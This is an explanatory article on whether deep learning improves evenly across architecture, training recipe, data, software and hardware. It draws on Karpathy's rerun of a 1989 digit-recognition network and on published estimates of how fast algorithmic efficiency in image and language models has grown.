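# Does Deep Learning Advance on Every Front? Algorithmic Progress and the Record of Failed Research Directions

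## What is the claim that deep learning advances on every front?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks, large mathematical models that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Language models, image recognition and speech recognition all rely on it. Its best systems have improved rapidly since 2012, when a network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers disagree about where the improvement comes from. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of the AI company OpenAI, makes the all-fronts claim that every part of the technology improves at once and no part contributes much more than the others. Critics reply that a few changes produced most of the gains, or that researchers mostly publish their successes, which makes progress look broader and steadier than it was. The answer matters for forecasting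 because a field with many independent sources of improvement can keep advancing if one of them fails, while a field that depends on a few large discoveries may stall between them.

### How training works

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large language models have billions of them. The numbers start out random, so the output is useless at first, and training changes them little by little.

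For a language model, one step of training goes as follows. The computer takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and runs it through the formula. This forward pass yields, for each position in the text, a probability for every token that might come next. A loss function then turns the quality of the prediction into a single number. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a probability of 0.25 costs −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 costs only 0.69. A backward pass computes the gradient: for each parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Finally the optimizer, which is the rule for updating the parameters, moves each of them a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

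w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

where w is a parameter, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A large training run repeats the cycle over trillions of tokens.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Engineers measure this compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. In an ordinary network, every parameter helps process every token, so training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A new method that reaches the same performance with half the FLOPs has a compute-equivalent gain of 2×.

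### The parts of the stack

Training a model takes an architecture, an optimizer and training recipe, data, systems software and hardware. Engineers call these layers a stack. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay on where the gains in language models came from, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives examples of progress in each layer.

The architecture is the form of the formula. Around 2017 and 2018, the Transformer, which relates each token directly to all the tokens before it, replaced the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so it is a scale-dependent improvement. The training recipe covers the optimizer and all the settings around it, including how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. Developers had that division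 wrong until 2022, when DeepMind's "Chinchilla" result, named after one of its models, corrected it. Byrnes suspects that the mistake lasted because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it took a series of very expensive runs.

Data improves when developers choose or make better text. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Nanochat, a small chatbot that Karpathy released in October 2025, learns from a far more carefully selected collection of educational pages. Systems software spreads the calculation over many chips and keeps them busy. FlashAttention, which reorganises how the Transformer's central calculation uses a chip's memory, made some training setups three times as fast. Hardware improves when new chips do more operations per dollar or can work with fewer bits per number.

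A study that counts only FLOPs will miss some of these gains. A better architecture or training recipe reduces the number of FLOPs needed, while better systems software and hardware leave that number roughly unchanged but make each FLOP faster or cheaper.

### Karpathy's version and Amodei's

Karpathy made his claim in October 2025 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel had asked whether the leading models would still resemble the Transformer in ten years. Karpathy replied that the Transformer did not exist in 2015, but engineers were already training large networks with forward passes, backward passes and gradient descent. He expects them to do the same in 2035, with a somewhat different architecture and with everything much bigger. Citing an exercise in which he modernised a network from 1989, he said that data, hardware, software and algorithms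 all have to improve simultaneously. He said that none of them "is winning too much" and that their contributions are "surprisingly equal".

Karpathy claims that every part has improved, that the parts depend on one another, and that their gains are equal in size. The dependence is easy to see, since a bigger network needs more text to make good use of the compute, more text takes more chips to process, and more chips sit idle without software to coordinate them. The claim about size is harder to assess, because gains in different parts multiply and Karpathy gave no unit for comparing them. Suppose the whole stack has become 100 times as efficient. Five parts with a gain of about 2.5× each would produce that total, and so would one part with a gain of 10× and four with about 1.8× each. Every part has improved in both cases, but only the first fits the word "equal", because in the second a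 single part accounts for half of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

Karpathy had put the matter differently a year earlier. He wrote in May 2024 that in 2011 progress had seemed to depend on better ideas, and that he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as big. After GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI described in 2020, he thought better algorithms had become "a bonus, not a necessity", at least for the time being. The two views are compatible, since the 2024 statement concerns what would bring the next gain and the 2025 statement concerns what brought the gains of three decades. Still, if algorithms are only a bonus during some period, the parts do not matter equally in that period.

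Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a similar picture in a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes at length. An innovation with what Amodei calls a "compute multiplier" of 2× lets a company score 40% on some coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. According to Amodei, every leading AI company regularly finds such multipliers. Many are small (around 1.2×), some are around 2×, and very occasionally one is around 10×. They can come from a change to the architecture or from a better way of running the model on its chips, and he says new chips have the same effect.

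Amodei agrees with Karpathy that improvement is constant and comes from many places. He does not say that the improvements contribute equally, and the sizes he gives suggest that they don't, since it takes nearly thirteen 1.2× improvements to match one 10× improvement. Whether the small or the large improvements contribute more in total depends on how often each kind occurs, which he describes only as "frequently" and "every once in a while".

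### The objection that a few changes did most of the work

Byrnes doubts both the breadth and the pace that Amodei describes. He thinks the Transformer made a huge difference and the Chinchilla correction mattered too, but that all other changes to the core learning method since 2018 combined have given less than a 10× improvement. He attributes a factor of two or three to mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only a portion of the network for each token. Five other familiar refinements, including a new way of encoding word order and a smoother learning rate schedule, together contribute less than 1.5×. He guesses 2× for the rest.

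Most of these figures go back to work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which relies on ablations. In an ablation, researchers train a model with a component and again without it, or with its older version, and compare the results to see how much the component contributed. The method isolates causes well, but two components may do overlapping work. Removing either one then harms performance only slightly, while removing both harms it a lot, so their separate contributions don't add up to their combined effect.

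Byrnes also suspects that some compute multipliers count the same progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of the theoretical capacity of its chips. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization drops to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software and bring utilization back to 60%. The rewrite is a real 1.5× gain for the company, but it only restores the utilization the company had before it bought the new chips. Multiplying the growth in chips by 1.5× therefore counts a recovery as an advance. Such gains are also limited, because no chip can run above 100% of its capacity.

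Byrnes wrote the essay quickly and says he has no experience training language models, so his numbers are an outsider's. Amodei can see improvements that his company has never published. That difference in access may explain some of their disagreement, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

One of Byrnes's own calculations fits Karpathy's view better than Byrnes's argument would suggest. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so that GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes's untested estimate is that cheaper hardware accounts for 6× of this, better learning algorithms 5×, software optimization 2.5× and better data 8×. On a logarithmic scale, each factor accounts for between about a seventh and about a third of the drop, so none is far ahead of the others. The gains are concentrated only within algorithms,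 where a couple of changes outweigh a long list of small ones. Part of the disagreement over the all-fronts claim is therefore about how finely to divide the stack.

### The objection that nobody records the failures

In 2020 a member of LessWrong, an internet forum with a strong interest in AI, posted a forecast called *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*. It multiplied the expected gains from better algorithms, larger budgets and better chips. For algorithms, it started from OpenAI's finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition had halved every 16 months, added examples from translation and game-playing, and estimated a further gain of 100 to 1,000× by 2030. Together, the three gains came to between 800,000 and 130 million times the effective compute of 2020.

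A commenter who did custom machine-learning work for companies criticized the part about algorithms. The commenter argued that once someone has solved a task, others can reach the same result with less effort because they know what a good solution looks like, so little can be learned about unsolved problems from faster training on AlexNet's old task. The commenter also thought the examples were cherry-picked from a few contests that hundreds of people were working on, and said that techniques that succeed in papers tend to do no better than the baseline when other people try them under slightly different conditions.

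A baseline is an existing method that researchers compare with a new one. It is weak if it is outdated, or if the researchers tuned it less carefully than their own method. The commenter's favourite example was a paper in *Nature* that used a deep neural network to predict where the aftershocks of an earthquake would strike. Another team later got better predictions from a model with a single neuron, which is hardly more than a simple regression. The deep network had worked, but the paper had not compared it with the right baseline.

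The commenter apologised for the quality of the references, explaining, "I don't bookmark negative findings, and neither does anyone." People laugh at such findings and move on, the commenter argued, and no one makes money by announcing that a line of research has little to offer. The post's author thanked the commenter and promised to put less weight on algorithms as a driving force. In a note now on the post, the author reports feeling "less confident and bullish" about algorithmic progress.

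If nobody keeps track of failures, the failures the commenter remembers are as selective a sample as the successes in the forecast. The commenter also wrote that the world had little more AI-powered technology in 2020 than in the 1980s, which is less plausible now.

A negative result is a finding that a method did not work or did not beat the baseline. In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues argue that such results are neglected because reviewers and readers often rate a paper mainly by how well its method predicts on selected problems. By that standard, a method that loses to the baseline has no value. They argue that this habit wastes the research community's effort and gives researchers the wrong incentives.

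An abandoned direction, by contrast, is a line of research that most of its practitioners left, whether or not anyone showed that it fails. Karpathy described one in the same conversation with Patel. For several years after 2013, much of the field, including OpenAI, trained programs to play video games by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good outcomes and lets it work out how to reach them. Karpathy now considers this "a misstep". His own project at the time, a program that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, came far too early. It clicked more or less at random, so it almost never earned a reward to learn from. Developers have since pursued the same goal starting from language models, with much better results. Researchers left the direction because a necessary ingredient was missing, so a list of failed ideas from 2017 would have included one that later succeeded.

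### Speed, spread and success rate

People in this debate often conflate how fast the best systems improve, how widely the gains are spread over the stack, and what share of attempts succeed. These can vary independently. In an invented example, laboratories A, B and C each cut the compute for a certain model by a factor of 7.6 in a year. A tried 100 ideas, and five worked, each with a gain of 1.5×. B got the same five gains from only ten ideas. C tried 20 ideas, and one worked, with a gain of 7.6×. All three improved at the same speed, and A and B had equally widespread gains, but B's success rate was ten times A's. C had the same 5% success rate as A, but all of its progress came from one place.

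Each question also needs its own evidence. To measure speed, researchers compare how much compute it took in different years to reach the same performance. To measure spread, they need ablations. To measure the success rate, they need a count of everything people tried, including the attempts they never wrote up, so a list of successes is not enough.

The 2020 exchange shows how easily an answer to one question can be taken as an answer to another. The commenter's remark about solved tasks was relevant to the forecast, since it questioned whether a trend in image recognition would carry over to new problems. The remark about forgotten failures was not relevant in the same way. Researchers had achieved the halving every 16 months despite all their failures, recorded or not, so a longer list of dead ends would not by itself slow that trend. Failures would matter to the forecast if good ideas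 were becoming rarer, or if the number of people and experiments could no longer grow fast enough to make up for failed attempts.

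## What does rerunning a 1989 neural network show?

For his claim, Karpathy cited a 2022 experiment in which he rebuilt a 1989 network that reads handwritten digits, then improved it with later methods and more data. He did not calculate how much the methods and the data each contributed, but the error counts he published are enough for a rough estimate.

### The 1989 network

In the late 1980s, engineers usually built character recognizers in two stages. They chose by hand which features of an image to measure, then trained a program to classify the measurements. In *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, Martin and Pittman observed that most people who applied neural networks to characters trained only the classifying stage. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained the whole system at once, from pixels to answer.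 Karpathy believes this was the earliest real-world use of a network trained that way.

The images came from zip codes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York. Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories used 7,291 digits for training and 2,007 for testing, each shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. Their network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small set of weights at many positions in the image, so it could detect the same kind of stroke anywhere. This sharing left it with only 9,760 parameters for about 65,000 connections. After 23 passes through the training images, which took three days on a workstation, the network misread 102 test images, or 5.0%. An ordinary network with about 10,700 parameters and no weight sharing misread 8.1%.

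### What Karpathy changed

Karpathy believed the original images no longer existed, so he took digits from MNIST, a larger collection that LeCun's group later assembled, and shrank them to the same size. He had to guess some details missing from the 1989 paper, such as some of the connections between two layers. He also replaced the original optimizer with the simple update rule given earlier, applied after every image. His version made 82 errors on 2,007 test images. It trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original.

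He then kept the network's size fixed, so that reading a digit would take no longer than before, and changed how he trained it.

| Version | Training images | Passes | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 1989 network | 7,291 | 23 | 82 |
| With a modern loss function | 7,291 | 23 | 87 |
| Also with the AdamW optimizer | 7,291 | 23 | 72 |
| Also with data augmentation | 7,291 | 60 | 43 |
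| Also with dropout and ReLU | 7,291 | 80 | 32 |
| Reproduction with more data | 50,000 | 100 | 54 |
| All changes and more data | 50,000 | not reported | 24 |

The 1989 network had ten output units, one for each digit. Training pushed the correct unit towards +1 and the others towards −1 by reducing the squared differences. Karpathy switched to the logarithmic loss that language models use, after converting the outputs z into probabilities:

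p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The network then made no errors on its training images but 87 on the test images. It was overfitting, which means memorising the training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter and shrinks the weights slightly at each step, reduced the test errors to 72.

The larger gains came from methods that counter overfitting. Karpathy first used data augmentation, which makes new training examples by altering existing ones. He shifted the images by up to one pixel horizontally or vertically, and the errors fell to 43. He then added dropout, which sets a random portion of a network's internal values to zero during training so that the network cannot rely too much on any one of them. He applied it to a quarter of the values entering the layer with the most parameters. He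 also made ReLU the function that each unit applies to its input. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Together, these two changes reduced the errors to 32. ReLU had brought no substantial gain when he tried it alone, so he credits dropout for most of the improvement.

### Dividing the gain

All the changes together reduced the errors from 82 to 24, a factor of 3.4, or ln(82/24) ≈ 1.23 on a logarithmic scale. The contribution of each source depends on which comes first:

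- The modern methods contribute ln(82/32) ≈ 0.94 if they come before the extra data, and ln(54/24) ≈ 0.81 if they come after it. The average is 0.88, or about 71% of the total.
- The extra data contributes ln(82/54) ≈ 0.42 if it comes first, and ln(32/24) ≈ 0.29 if it comes second. The average is 0.35, or about 29%.

Better methods reduced errors by a factor of about 2.4, and more data reduced them by a factor of about 1.4. Each helps less when the other is already in place, probably because augmentation and dropout provide some of the same benefit as additional images.

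Augmentation and dropout account for about 86% of the improvement from 82 to 32 errors, and the new loss function and optimizer account for the remaining 14%. It is debatable whether augmentation counts as a method, since its purpose is to imitate a larger dataset. In the order that Karpathy made the changes, augmentation and the extra images account for about 65% of the whole gain. If augmentation is counted as data, the same runs therefore suggest that data mattered most.

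### How much the estimate can bear

The shares do not account for a large increase in compute. The network saw about 168,000 examples in the reproduction, 583,000 with the full modern recipe, and 5 million in the run that only added data, about 30 times as many as in the reproduction. That last run would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation. Karpathy found that extra passes alone made no substantial difference with the original setup, so longer training does not by itself explain the gain from the modern methods. But augmentation and dropout needed the longer training to work, and the calculation counts the effect of that training as part of theirs.

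The calculation gives hardware and software no separate share, although the 3,000-fold speedup is by far the largest number in the exercise. A compute-equivalent gain would normally put speed and errors in a common unit, but Karpathy's check suggests that with 7,291 images and a network of this size, no amount of extra training would have brought the 1989 recipe down to 32 errors. Without a common unit, the experiment cannot show that hardware, data and algorithms contributed equally.

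The 29% figure may understate how much the extra data helped. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989), which came from the same group soon after the zip code paper, described a smaller network that the group later called LeNet 1. In the mid-1990s, *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues) reported that this network misread 1.7% of test images after training on 60,000 MNIST digits. Karpathy's reproduction misread 2.7% after training on 50,000. The comparison is loose because the networks and test images differ, but it suggests that his version of the 1989 recipe was a somewhat weak baseline for measuring what more data could do.

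Chance also affects the counts. A network with a true error rate of 4.1% won't make exactly 82 errors on every set of 2,007 images. The standard deviation is

√(2007 × 0.041 × 0.959) ≈ 9

so the results of 82, 87 and 72 are hard to tell apart, and even the step from 43 to 32 may be partly luck. The drop from 82 to 32 is much too large for that. If the four counts in the calculation vary independently, each share has a standard error of about ten percentage points. LeCun and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with their postal digits. Once their recognizers made only about 60 errors on the 2,007 test images, they were uncomfortable with the statistical uncertainty and moved to a larger test set.

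MNIST is also much easier to read than the postal digits were. The originals probably still exist, since Stanford distributes a set with exactly 7,291 training and 2,007 test images, credited to LeCun's group. According to its description, the test set is "notoriously" difficult and an error rate of 2.5% is excellent. Chaaban and Scheessele (2007), in *Human Performance on the USPS Database*, asked four students to identify all 2,007 test digits. Three got 47 wrong each, and the other got 65 wrong. Many of the digits are hard to read because a program separated them badly from the rest of the zip code. Le Cun and colleagues traced about half of their second network's errors to this faulty separation and another quarter to wrong labels. LeCun's group estimated that people misread only 0.2% of MNIST digits, which would be about four images out of 2,007.

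If Karpathy's methods had reduced the original 102 errors in the same proportion as his own 82, about 40 would have remained, fewer than any of the four students made. This is possible, because a network trained on badly cut digits can learn to recognize some of them. But the gain on the real task would probably have been smaller, because many of the 102 errors came from flaws in the images and labels that no change to the loss function or optimizer can repair.

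### Choosing improvements with hindsight

Karpathy knew in 2022 which ideas had lasted. A researcher in 1989 would have had to find the same changes among all the others that seemed promising at the time. The rerun therefore measures how much the surviving methods help, but not how many ideas people tried for each one that survived or how long the search took. The same limitation applies to any rerun of an old system with modern methods, including the classroom version in Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now"* (2023), in which students on a shared computing platform reproduce the 1989 result and then add modern "tricks".

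Karpathy's rerun can show how much better a 1989 network could have been with today's knowledge, but its reliance on hindsight makes it a poor guide to how steadily, or on how many fronts, the field advanced. Data augmentation removed more errors than any other change in his sequence, and LeCun and colleagues were already training on shifted, rotated and skewed copies of their digits by the mid-1990s. Karpathy had wondered whether the technique was a more recent innovation because he did not see it in the 1989 paper. Since it was available within a few years, the improvement did not accumulate evenly over the 33 years.

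Even with hindsight, some of Karpathy's attempts failed. He tried weight normalization, which rescales the weights to make training easier, and a few other ideas, but got no substantial improvement. He also built a tiny vision Transformer, a Transformer adapted to images, with about as many parameters and operations as the original network, but it could not match the convolutional design. He gave no error counts for these attempts, so a reader cannot tell whether they came close. He seems to have judged every change on the same 2,007 test images, since he describes no separate set for making such choices. This would favour changes that happened to suit those images, though with so few comparisons the effect is probably small.

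The Transformer's failure here is unsurprising, because its advantage depends on scale and this network has fewer than 10,000 parameters. According to Karpathy, other innovations, such as residual connections (shortcuts that let a signal skip layers) and several kinds of normalization, also matter only in much larger models. By fixing the size of the network, he excluded most of the progress in architecture since 1989. He also started from a network that already had the convolutional design, which had reduced the error rate from 8.1% to 5.0% in the original experiments. The rerun therefore leaves out the largest gains from architecture and can't measure what architecture contributed.

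LeCun's group did not know in advance what would work, so their history avoids the hindsight problem. On MNIST, they went from 1.7% errors with LeNet 1, which had about 3,000 parameters, to 1.1% with LeNet 4, which had 17,000. LeNet 5 had 60,000 parameters and also trained on distorted copies of the digits, and it reached 0.9%. LeCun and colleagues explained that five years earlier they had not considered a network like LeNet 5 because it would have needed several months of training and more data than they had. They attributed the field's rapid progress to cheaper and more powerful computers, algorithms that took advantage of them, and large databases, but did not claim that the three contributed equally. This supports the part of Karpathy's claim that concerns dependence, since the group could not use the better network until they had the computers and the data.

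### The 2025 retelling

In 2022 Karpathy called the gains from more data "modest" and thought that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to keep improving the system. Commenting on the post that year, he gave most of the credit for AlexNet's leap in 2012 to the engineers who had made chips faster and cheaper, because LeCun would have recognized its architecture and training method.

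When he described the experiment to Patel three years later, he said that modern algorithms had let him halve the error, but that to go further he had to make the training set ten times larger, and then train for much longer with dropout and similar methods. His numbers were only slightly off, since the errors fell by about 61% and the training set grew about sevenfold. The change in order matters more, because in the retelling, progress beyond the first halving required more data and computation. In the 2022 account, dropout and the longer training came before the extra data, and the errors fell from 82 to 32 without any additional images.

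Patel was surprised that three decades of progress had only halved the error. Karpathy replied that half is a lot, and that he had been shocked by the need to improve everything, naming "architecture, optimizer, loss function". In the experiment, though, the network's layers stayed the same, the optimizer's gain was within the range of chance, and the new loss function left slightly more test errors than the old one. Perhaps the loss function and optimizer helped more once augmentation and dropout were in place. Testing this would have required removing the new loss function and optimizer from the final version, and Karpathy reported no such ablation.

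## How fast do algorithms improve, and how is that measured?

Karpathy rebuilt a single network, so his experiment could not show how fast the whole field improves. Researchers estimate that rate from models published over many years.

Suppose that in 2020 a language model needs 8 × 10²¹ FLOPs to reach a certain score, and that in 2022 a better design reaches the same score with 10²¹ FLOPs. The compute-equivalent gain is 8×. The requirement has halved three times in 24 months, so the halving time is eight months and the gain per year is √8 ≈ 2.8×. In general, a halving time of T months corresponds to a yearly gain of

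2^(12/T)

so 16 months means about 1.7× a year, and a gain of 10× a year means a halving time of 3.6 months. Researchers also multiply the actual compute by the gain and call the result effective compute. A laboratory that spends the full 8 × 10²¹ FLOPs on the 2022 design has an effective compute of 6.4 × 10²² FLOPs, because it would have needed that much with the 2020 design. This holds only if the gain is the same at both scales.

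Researchers can estimate the rate of algorithmic progress by tracking how the compute needed to reach a fixed score changes over time, or by fitting an equation that relates performance to compute and date. Anson Ho, who worked on several of the best-known estimates, calls these approaches "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics" in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review for Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI.

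### Following a fixed score

The 2020 forecast on LessWrong used a fixed-score estimate from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020). The target was AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images. Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of later networks, counted how many passes through the training images each needed to match that score, and multiplied the count by the FLOPs per pass.

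EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many FLOPs per pass, so it used 44 times less compute. The compute required had halved about every 16 months since 2012. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the regular improvement in computer chips, would have given about an 11-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed about 1.6 times as much as chips.

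The 44× depends on details that have little to do with algorithms. AlexNet's creators trained it for 90 passes, but it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule of every network except AlexNet. Under the standard schedule, many networks matched AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the 31st pass, when the learning rate fell to a tenth of its previous value. The smoother schedule hardly changed the final accuracy but often raised the measured efficiency by 2× to 4×. At the rate they reported, a 4× gain equals more than two and a half years of progress.

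The choice of score matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated halving times for several levels of accuracy on ImageNet, counting only a network's best guess:

| Accuracy to reach | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

An old design can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, so newer designs save little. It might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or never reach it, so the measured saving can be almost arbitrarily large. AlexNet's accuracy by this measure is about 63%, near the easy end of the table. Erdil and Besiroglu think that this low target made Hernandez and Brown underestimate progress. The low target can't fully explain the difference between the two estimates, though, because even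 the 60% target gives a halving time of less than eight months, compared with the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found. The choice of networks and how their compute was estimated must also matter.

### Fitting a statistical model

Researchers who fit an equation to all the models at once do not have to pick a score. As Ho explained in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), this in effect averages over different scores, but it requires a lot of data and assumes a relation between compute and performance that is unlikely to be exactly right.

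Erdil and Besiroglu did this for ImageNet, starting from 124 published networks. They assumed that the logarithm of effective compute rises by a fixed amount each year and in proportion to the logarithm of actual compute. The fitted coefficients were 0.159 for each year and 0.154 for compute, so a year of progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154) ≈ 2.8. They then refitted the equation to many random resamples of the data and estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

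The most widely cited estimate for language models uses the same approach. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 themselves. About 230 of the models came with the necessary information. The performance measure was the loss on standard collections of text from Wikipedia and from an older corpus called the Penn Treebank. In simplified form, their equation is

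L = A / (N·e^(a·t))^α + B / (D·e^(b·t))^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training text, and t the time in years. The first term is the error that remains because the model is too small, and the second is the error that remains because it has seen too little text. The rates a and b represent algorithmic progress: each year, a model performs as if it had e^a times as many parameters and e^b times as much text.

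The fit gave a ≈ 0.06 and b ≈ 0.9. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up to about 0.96 a year, which gives a halving time of ln 2 / 0.96 ≈ 0.72 years, or between eight and nine months. The individual rates are much less reliable than their sum, since neither is distinguishable from zero on its own and a larger estimate of one comes with a smaller estimate of the other.

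An early version of the study gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time. In the published version, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, which is a gain of between 1.5× and 64× a year. The familiar "3× a year" is the middle of that wide range. When they applied the fixed-score method to their data, they got halving times of 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months for targets set at the performance of Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher, respectively, three language models from 2019 to 2021.

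Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Ho and colleagues warned that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×. The extension also assumes the gain is the same at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a total of only 7.9× in very small training runs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

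*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to how economists measure productivity growth, which is the economic growth left over after accounting for added workers and machines. Algorithmic progress is likewise the improvement left over after accounting for compute. It therefore includes better training text, which Ho and colleagues could not separate from better use of the same text. It also includes increases in the length of text that models can take into account at once. Ho and colleagues roughly calculated that these increases reduced the loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as all algorithmic progress did.

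### Laboratories with unequal algorithms

Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, raised a more basic problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The equation makes progress depend only on the date, which implies that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill argues that they don't, and that a laboratory decides how much data and compute to use after seeing how well its algorithms work.

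The equation has no term for a laboratory's skill, which can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also train on the most text, their models have a low loss for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole effect to the text. This leaves too little improvement to be explained by the passage of time, so progress looks slower than it was. But a company whose algorithms already put it ahead of its competitors may see no need for a larger dataset, and the fit then makes progress look too fast.

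Whitfill used artificial data in which efficiency improved by 45% a year to test how large the effect could be. The method estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between hidden skill and the amount of text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much Whitfill let the laboratories differ, so they illustrate the problem but do not show how large it is in real data.

Experiments suggest that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate b is too high. They calculated b by dividing how fast the loss term falls per year, estimated as 0.036, by how strongly it responds to more text, estimated as 0.040. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments and a later replication varied the amount of text while keeping the algorithms fixed, so a laboratory's skill could not distort the result. The response was about 0.37, which makes b about nine times smaller. Taken literally, this would lengthen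 a halving time of eight months to about six years, equivalent to a gain of 1.12× a year.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the experiments and the published models differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues had also noticed the mismatch and offered another explanation. Most of their models used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOPs, a range in which the Chinchilla curve and an earlier, flatter one look similar. That similarity may explain why the equation gave a weak response, and the bias could be smaller than ninefold. Settling the matter would take experiments that deliberately assign compute or algorithms, rather than observations of what laboratories chose.

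### Newer estimates

Most estimates since 2024 are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of capability to compare models that had no test in common. They assumed that capability equals k times the logarithm of compute, plus a term for the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation comes in several sizes with the same training recipe. This method partly answers Whitfill's objection, but the estimate of k rests on only 12 models.

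The average k was 0.168, and the quality term of the leading models rose by 0.297 a year, which implies a yearly gain of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6×. Using k from Llama 2 alone gives 4×, and using k from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1× to 50×. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure, the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. They estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year.

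The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper again uses the fixed-score method, this time with models from 2023 to 2025. Scher chose several levels on an index of ten tests and tracked the least compute needed to reach each one. That compute fell by a median of 16× a year and a weighted average of about 60×, with individual levels ranging from about 2× to almost 30,000×. The most extreme rate came from a level reached first by xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, and about a week later by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used far less. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week, but Scher found that the trend remained very steep without Grok 3.

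Scher calls the result catch-up progress, because it measures how little compute others need to reach a level already attained. Followers have an easier task, as the anonymous commenter pointed out in 2020, and they can train smaller models on text generated by the leading model. Catch-up progress can therefore be much faster than progress at the frontier, where nobody has a stronger model to learn from. One reader thought the method unreliable because its results varied so widely. Their forecasts for the following year were similar, though. Scher expected the compute needed to reach a given level to fall about 20-fold, and the reader expected about 13-fold.

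Progress also seems to differ by task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best accuracy attainable with a given amount of compute. On four of six tests, the limit fitted to older models also described the newer ones well. The limit kept rising only in mathematics. If algorithms had become several times more efficient each year on every task, the limits should have risen on the other tests too, unless models were already close to the maximum score.

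| Estimate | Models | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image networks, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image networks, from 2012 | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | AI agents, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Language models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
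| Scher, overall judgement | Language models, 2023–2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Anson Ho's review | Language models, recent | 10× | 2× to 50× |

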